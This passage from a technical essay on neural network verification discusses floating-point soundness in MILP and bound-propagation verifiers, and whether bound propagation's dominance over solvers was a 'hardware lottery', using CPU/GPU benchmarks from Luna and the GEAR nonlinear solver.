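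Gurobi also treats a number within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number as whole. In the MILP encoding, h ≤ uδ forces a ReLU's output h to zero when δ = 0. If u is 100, a δ of 0.00001 counts as zero but allows an output of 0.001. This can create a false counterexample. A verifier can catch one by running the network on it, but a false proof, like those in Zombori and colleagues' attack, is harder to catch.

SMT-based verifiers also used floating point. Zombori and colleagues note that Reluplex's developers considered the rounding problem and chose floating point for speed. So verifiers had given up strict soundness before they moved to GPUs. The move usually also meant going from 64 to 32 bits, which made rounding about 500 million times coarser, and it left the order of addition to the library.

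Bound propagation is in one way easier to make numerically sound than a solver. Every allowed slope and multiplier gives a valid bound, so errors in tuning them don't affect soundness. A verifier could tune in fast 32-bit arithmetic, then recompute only the bounds it relies on in 64-bit arithmetic with outward rounding. That would make the verifier's own arithmetic sound, but it would still have to account separately for rounding in the network itself.

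A program can repair LP bounds similarly, by taking the solver's dual multipliers and recomputing the bound with outward rounding. Jia and Rinard suggest building verifiers on MILP solvers that do this. Murray describes a later MILP verifier, FMIPVerify, that accounts for the network's floating-point errors, but its tests used images of only 7 × 7 pixels.

### What exact answers cost

Exact MILP solvers work with fractions and don't round, but Jia and Rinard see three obstacles to using them to verify neural networks. The solvers would probably be too slow for the millions of operations in a network. The verifier would also have to compute the intermediate bounds exactly before it could set up the MILP. Finally, the result would apply only to a network that itself runs in exact arithmetic, which no deep learning library they knew of offered.

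Before Tobler and colleagues' program can certify anything, it has to bound how much each weight matrix can stretch its input. For the CIFAR-10 network, this takes tens of hours with exact fractions. Murray did it in 19.5 seconds with 64-bit arithmetic and a running bound on the errors, and the results agreed to about ten digits.

A solver can also write out a proof for a small, separate program to check. For branch and bound, the proof could be the list of splits and the multipliers that settle each remaining subproblem. The solver could then round freely, because only the checker would need exact arithmetic. But with 200,000 subproblems on the Base network and one slope per ReLU, the slopes alone could take 2.5 GB, and the checker would have to recompute every bound. The proof would also still be about the network computed in real arithmetic, not in floating point.

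Changing the network can remove the rounding problem. Suppose every activation is a multiple of one fixed step and every weight is a multiple of another. Each exact sum is then a multiple of the two steps multiplied together. If the hardware's error is less than half that product, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum, whatever the order of addition, so the verifier and the deployed network agree exactly. However, developers have to train the network in this restricted form, and Jia and Rinard noted that researchers had studied robust training for such networks much less than for ordinary ones.

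## Was the rise of bound propagation a hardware lottery?

The rise of bound propagation was only partly a hardware lottery. GPUs and deep learning software gave it a large early advantage over solvers, but it also beats LP-based search on CPUs, and it suits GPUs for the same reason that neural networks do.

### Hooker's argument

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The main example is deep learning. Researchers invented backpropagation in 1963, reinvented it twice, and by 1989 were using it to train convolutional networks, but most of the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as a promising direction.

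Hooker blames this delay largely on hardware. CPUs were bad at large matrix products because all the data had to pass through a single channel between the processor and its memory. GPUs, developed for video games and animation, turned out to be good at them. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another group solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

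Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly worked in LISP and Prolog, which are good for expressing logical rules but awkward for neural networks. Hooker argues that the long popularity of rule-based AI is hard to separate from how well it fit these languages. Torch, the forerunner of PyTorch, did not come out until 2002.

The essay also argues that specialized chips make it harder to pursue unconventional research ideas. Capsule networks, for example, were meant to fix some weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips), because their unusual operations are not plain matrix products. Designing a new chip takes two to three years and typically costs $30 million to $80 million, so manufacturers mostly design for ideas that are already popular.

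Hooker admits that the argument is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different hardware.

### Replies and refinements

Later writers mostly accept the idea but qualify it. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) apply it to machine translation in *First Tragedy, then Parse*. Researchers had tried neural networks in translation systems by 2006, but the approach caught on only when GPUs became powerful enough. It then took over the field's annual competitions within about two years. They add that researchers can also influence hardware by writing algorithms for hardware that isn't widely available yet, which gives manufacturers a reason to build it.

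Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, points out that a hardware lottery can also speed up progress, because it concentrates effort on ideas that existing machines can run. But other ideas may have to wait, however good they are. Yazdanbakhsh suggests chips that combine fixed circuits for the most common operations with a more flexible part for new ones.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) adds the most useful refinement here, which is that a hardware lottery doesn't prove the losing ideas were better. Hardware makes some ideas easier to work on, those ideas attract more people and better tools, and eventually their success can look inevitable. This claim is weaker than Hooker's definition and easier to believe.

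Nobody seems to have applied the idea to neural network verification, but its predictions are fairly clear. If bound propagation won only because of its tools, it should lose to solvers on CPUs and do badly on problems not designed with GPUs in mind. Its lead should come from engineering that solvers never received and from benchmarks full of networks that suit GPUs.

### Would it have lost on CPUs?

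Probably not. On a single CPU core, β-CROWN was already about ten times as fast as LP-based search on the Base network, and the gap was larger on Wide and Deep. For small networks, a GPU can even slow bound propagation down. LeCates and Wu ran Luna, their C++ program for tuned bounds, on 11 benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2025, once with 40 CPU cores and once with 40 CPU cores and an A100 GPU. These are the average times for six of the benchmarks:

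| Benchmark | Weights and biases per network | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 0.47 s | 2.27 s |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 1.41 s | 3.94 s |
| Approximate controllers | 203,000 | 2.96 s | 4.95 s |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 4.26 s | 2.80 s |
| CORA image classifiers | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 8.37 s | 5.25 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 44.9 s | 13.3 s |

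The CPU was faster on 6 of the 11 benchmarks. On small networks there is probably too little arithmetic to offset the time it takes to start the GPU. On CIFAR-100, the GPU's advantage is larger than the table shows. The GPU finished all 200 instances within the five-minute limit, while the CPU finished 170, and the CPU average leaves out all the larger networks because the program Luna was compared with timed out on them.

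The two sets of runs used different clusters and only computed bounds, without splitting. Even for a small network, verifying a hard property can lead to a search with many thousands of subproblems, where a GPU would help.

CPU runs are also an imperfect guide to a world without GPUs. β-CROWN and Luna rely on Torch or PyTorch even when they run on a CPU, and those libraries might be much less developed if people didn't train networks on GPUs. The basic method doesn't depend on these libraries, since CROWN began as a numpy program and Müller and colleagues started from a version of DeepPoly that ran in parallel on CPUs. Slope tuning relies heavily on automatic differentiation, but that doesn't need a GPU.

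### Did solvers get the same engineering?

The rise of bound propagation was not a hardware lottery. The strongest argument that it was is that its developers didn't have to build fast convolutions, automatic differentiation or optimizers, because other people had already built them for training. Even Luna relies on a standard Torch class to keep track of the slopes and move data to the GPU.

Bound propagation could use standard library operations, but methods that needed slightly different ones were harder to implement. The active-set method of De Palma and colleagues, which uses a tighter relaxation than the triangle, needs a convolution that leaves out selected inputs. Wang and colleagues list this as a drawback because someone has to write that convolution in low-level code. When they tested the published program, it couldn't run on two of their seven networks, whose convolutions pad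 the image unevenly. The method was also slower for mathematical reasons, so better library support might not have made it competitive.

General LP solvers were further behind, with no competitive GPU version until 2023. In 2021, Wang and colleagues wrote that LP verifiers "cannot be accelerated on GPUs". That was a fair description of the software available then, but not of the LP relaxation itself.

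On the CPU, however, the solvers were better engineered. Gurobi is a mature commercial product, while β-CROWN was research code built on a library that used multiple cores poorly. β-CROWN still outperformed the solvers, so unequal engineering can't explain the whole result.

Solver-style methods could also use the new software. NeuralSAT, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2025, learns clauses like an SMT solver but computes bounds with auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN uses. According to *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), NeuralSAT uses the GPU only on large benchmarks.

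Borrowing was easiest for teams that already worked in Python. Before Luna, a C++ verifier such as Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, would have had to call a Python program and wait for it to start, a delay that matters on small problems. For the sentence classifiers, auto_LiRPA took 5.1 seconds per instance on the CPU and Luna took 0.47, with equally tight bounds on average.

### Did the benchmarks favor GPUs?

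*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) extends Hooker's idea to the choice of test problems. Some methods look better than their rivals only because of the benchmarks a field happens to use. Once a method has a good reputation, more people work on and tune it, so its results improve further.

The size of the verification benchmarks doesn't by itself favor GPUs. The six benchmarks on which Luna ran faster on the CPU contain 1,500 of the 2,004 instances, and the tiny sentence classifiers account for more than half of the total. The large image networks favor GPUs, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed some of the largest. Luna supports only 11 of the competition's 16 regular benchmarks, so the balance could differ in the full set.

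The kind of network is a more serious source of bias. Nearly all the networks in these 11 benchmarks are made of fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLUs, the parts that GPUs and tensor libraries handle best. These are the networks that people build and want to verify, so the bias could arise without anyone rigging the competition. But the results can't show how well bound propagation does on other kinds of problems.

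### Does it win on problems that nobody built for GPUs?

*GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies bound propagation outside neural networks. It solves nonlinear programs, which are problems of finding the smallest value of a formula subject to constraints. The formulas can contain products, quotients, logarithms and sines, but every variable must be continuous and have a finite range. The team includes Huan Zhang, the first author of CROWN.

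Like a neural network verifier, GEAR divides a box into smaller boxes and bounds each one. But a verifier only has to show that the minimum is positive. GEAR has to find the minimum, and it must ignore points that violate the constraints. The main loop works like this:

1. Treat the objective and all the constraints as outputs of one PyTorch graph, and use bound propagation to find a linear lower bound on each of them over every box in the batch.
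2. Combine these linear functions, with multipliers, into a lower bound on the objective that takes the constraints into account.
3. Discard a box if the constraint bounds show that it contains no allowed point, or if its lower bound is no better than the best solution found so far.
4. Look for better solutions by taking gradient steps from many starting points at once.
5. Split the remaining boxes and repeat, with up to thousands of boxes in a batch.

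Zhou and colleagues use a tiny problem to show why the multipliers are necessary. Minimize x between 0 and 1, subject to x ≥ 1/2. The answer is 1/2, but a bound on x alone is 0 for any box that contains 0, and further splitting can't raise it. Writing the constraint as 1/2 − x ≤ 0 and adding it with a multiplier λ ≥ 0 gives

x + λ(1/2 − x)

As with β-CROWN's split multipliers, the minimum over the box is a valid lower bound. With λ = 1, the expression equals 1/2 everywhere, the exact answer. The constraint can also rule out a box directly. When x is between 0 and 0.4, the value of 1/2 − x is at least 0.1, so the constraint allows no point in that box.

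GEAR's bounds are often looser than those of an LP. For a product of two variables, an LP can use four bounding planes together, while GEAR's backward pass uses only one. As in neural network verification, GEAR compensates by bounding many boxes at once.

Zhou and colleagues tested GEAR on 505 problems from two standard collections, with a limit of 180 seconds per problem. A problem counted as solved if the solver found a solution that satisfied the constraints to within 10⁻⁶ and proved that it was within about 0.01% of the best possible value. All the solvers ran on the same workstation, with an 8-core Ryzen 9700X processor and an RTX 5090 GPU. GEAR used both, while the six rival global solvers could use only the CPU, so the comparison isn't between hardware of equal cost. Gurobi ran 16 threads on one problem at a time, and solvers that couldn't search in parallel, such as BARON, worked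 on 16 problems at once with one thread each.

| Problems | Number | GEAR | Gurobi | SCIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 505 | 421 | 401 | 364 |
| Up to 20 constraints | 330 | 322 | 298 | 278 |
| More than 20 constraints | 175 | 99 | 103 | 86 |
| With exponentials, logarithms, square roots or trigonometric functions | 147 | 131 | 110 | 100 |
| With polynomials and quotients only | 358 | 290 | 291 | 264 |
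| More than 1,000 variables | 26 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

GEAR solved 38 problems that Gurobi didn't, but missed 18 that Gurobi solved. It also solved 16 that none of its six rivals could. But GEAR was slow on easy problems. On problems that both GEAR and at least one rival solved, the fastest rival typically took less than a tenth of a second and GEAR took 4 to 29 seconds, partly because it takes a few seconds to start. With a time limit under 35 seconds, Gurobi would have solved more problems than GEAR.

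Sixteen of the 18 losses to Gurobi were on problems with many constraints that multiply variables together, such as the design of water networks. Both programs started from LP relaxations of about the same strength, so the difference came from the search. Gurobi, which uses warm starts and cuts, processed 2,900 to 40,000 nodes per second, while GEAR's own LP search for such problems, which runs on the CPU, processed a median of 27. When GEAR then passed the unsolved boxes to the GPU, the GPU's looser bounds typically closed less than 1% of the remaining gap.

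The 20-problem lead over Gurobi is weaker evidence for bound propagation than it looks. Zhou and colleagues read the logs for the 22 problems that GEAR solved and neither Gurobi nor SCIP did:

- For nine of them, GEAR used special proofs for particular kinds of problem, such as finding the largest polygon with a given diameter.
- For three, it exploited symmetry between the variables and tightened their ranges.
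- For six, a rival's solution violated a constraint by slightly more than the tolerance, or in one case by much more.
- For the other four, GEAR's general bounds were tighter than its rivals' relaxations.

A CPU solver could use the same special proofs. Large batches also mattered less than one might expect. GEAR solved 293 of its 421 problems without splitting the box, and used a median of only 318 boxes on the other 128.

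A better sign of what bound propagation contributed is a test in which Zhou and colleagues added GEAR's parts one group at a time. A plain verifier pipeline solved none of the 505 problems because it could not produce and keep a feasible solution. Adding preliminary simplification and other steps on the CPU raised the count to 219, and adding the GPU search for solutions raised it to 269. Constraint multipliers and clipping then raised it to 366, the largest gain from any of the GPU parts. Zhou and colleagues didn't run GEAR without a GPU, so it is unknown how much of this gain depended on the hardware.

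GEAR's results count against the strong version of the lottery claim, because bound propagation was useful on problems that contain no neural network. They also show that an LP is still better when many constraints interact. An ordinary verification problem has few such constraints, because apart from splits and cuts it constrains only the input.

### Why the fit was not just luck

The best argument against calling the rise of bound propagation a hardware lottery is that it uses the same matrices as the network, so a chip that runs a network fast will usually propagate bounds through it fast too. If manufacturers had developed chips for some other kind of network, bound propagation would probably have suited those chips too. The simplex method doesn't benefit in the same way, because its pivots have little to do with the network's structure.

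However, GPUs helped determine which neural network designs became common. *The Giant Hippocampus* explains that the Transformer's attention and feed-forward layers consist largely of dense matrix operations, which GPUs run efficiently. This made the Transformer easier to train and led to more tools, larger versions and more investment. Designs that fit GPUs badly, such as capsule networks, were at a disadvantage. By the time people needed to verify large networks, GPUs had already favored the kind of network that bound propagation handles well.

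Luck played a part, but most of it came before anyone wrote a verifier. Chips made for video games happened to be good at training neural networks. Given those networks, it was much less of a coincidence that the winning verifiers used the same chips. If the hardware of the 2000s had been better suited to systems built from logical rules, SMT solvers might well have been the natural way to verify those systems.

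Very small networks give some idea of what verification might look like without GPUs. MILP solvers are still useful on them, as they were on Lu and Kumar's smaller MNIST network. For some very small fully connected networks, Wang and colleagues used Gurobi on 16 CPU threads to compute β-CROWN's intermediate bounds, because it was fast enough and its tighter bounds helped a lot.

In the earlier cutting-plane example, the triangle relaxation let ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) fall to −0.25, although its true minimum is 0. If this difference is the input of another ReLU, an LP-based bound makes that ReLU look unstable. A MILP solver finds the exact minimum, so the ReLU needs no relaxation or split.

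Wang and colleagues write that solvers aren't practical for larger networks. Hooker argues that CPUs couldn't train deep networks, apart from rare efforts on thousands of cores, so without GPUs there would have been far fewer large networks. Solvers might then have remained the standard verifiers for much longer, mainly because few people would have had a network too big for them.
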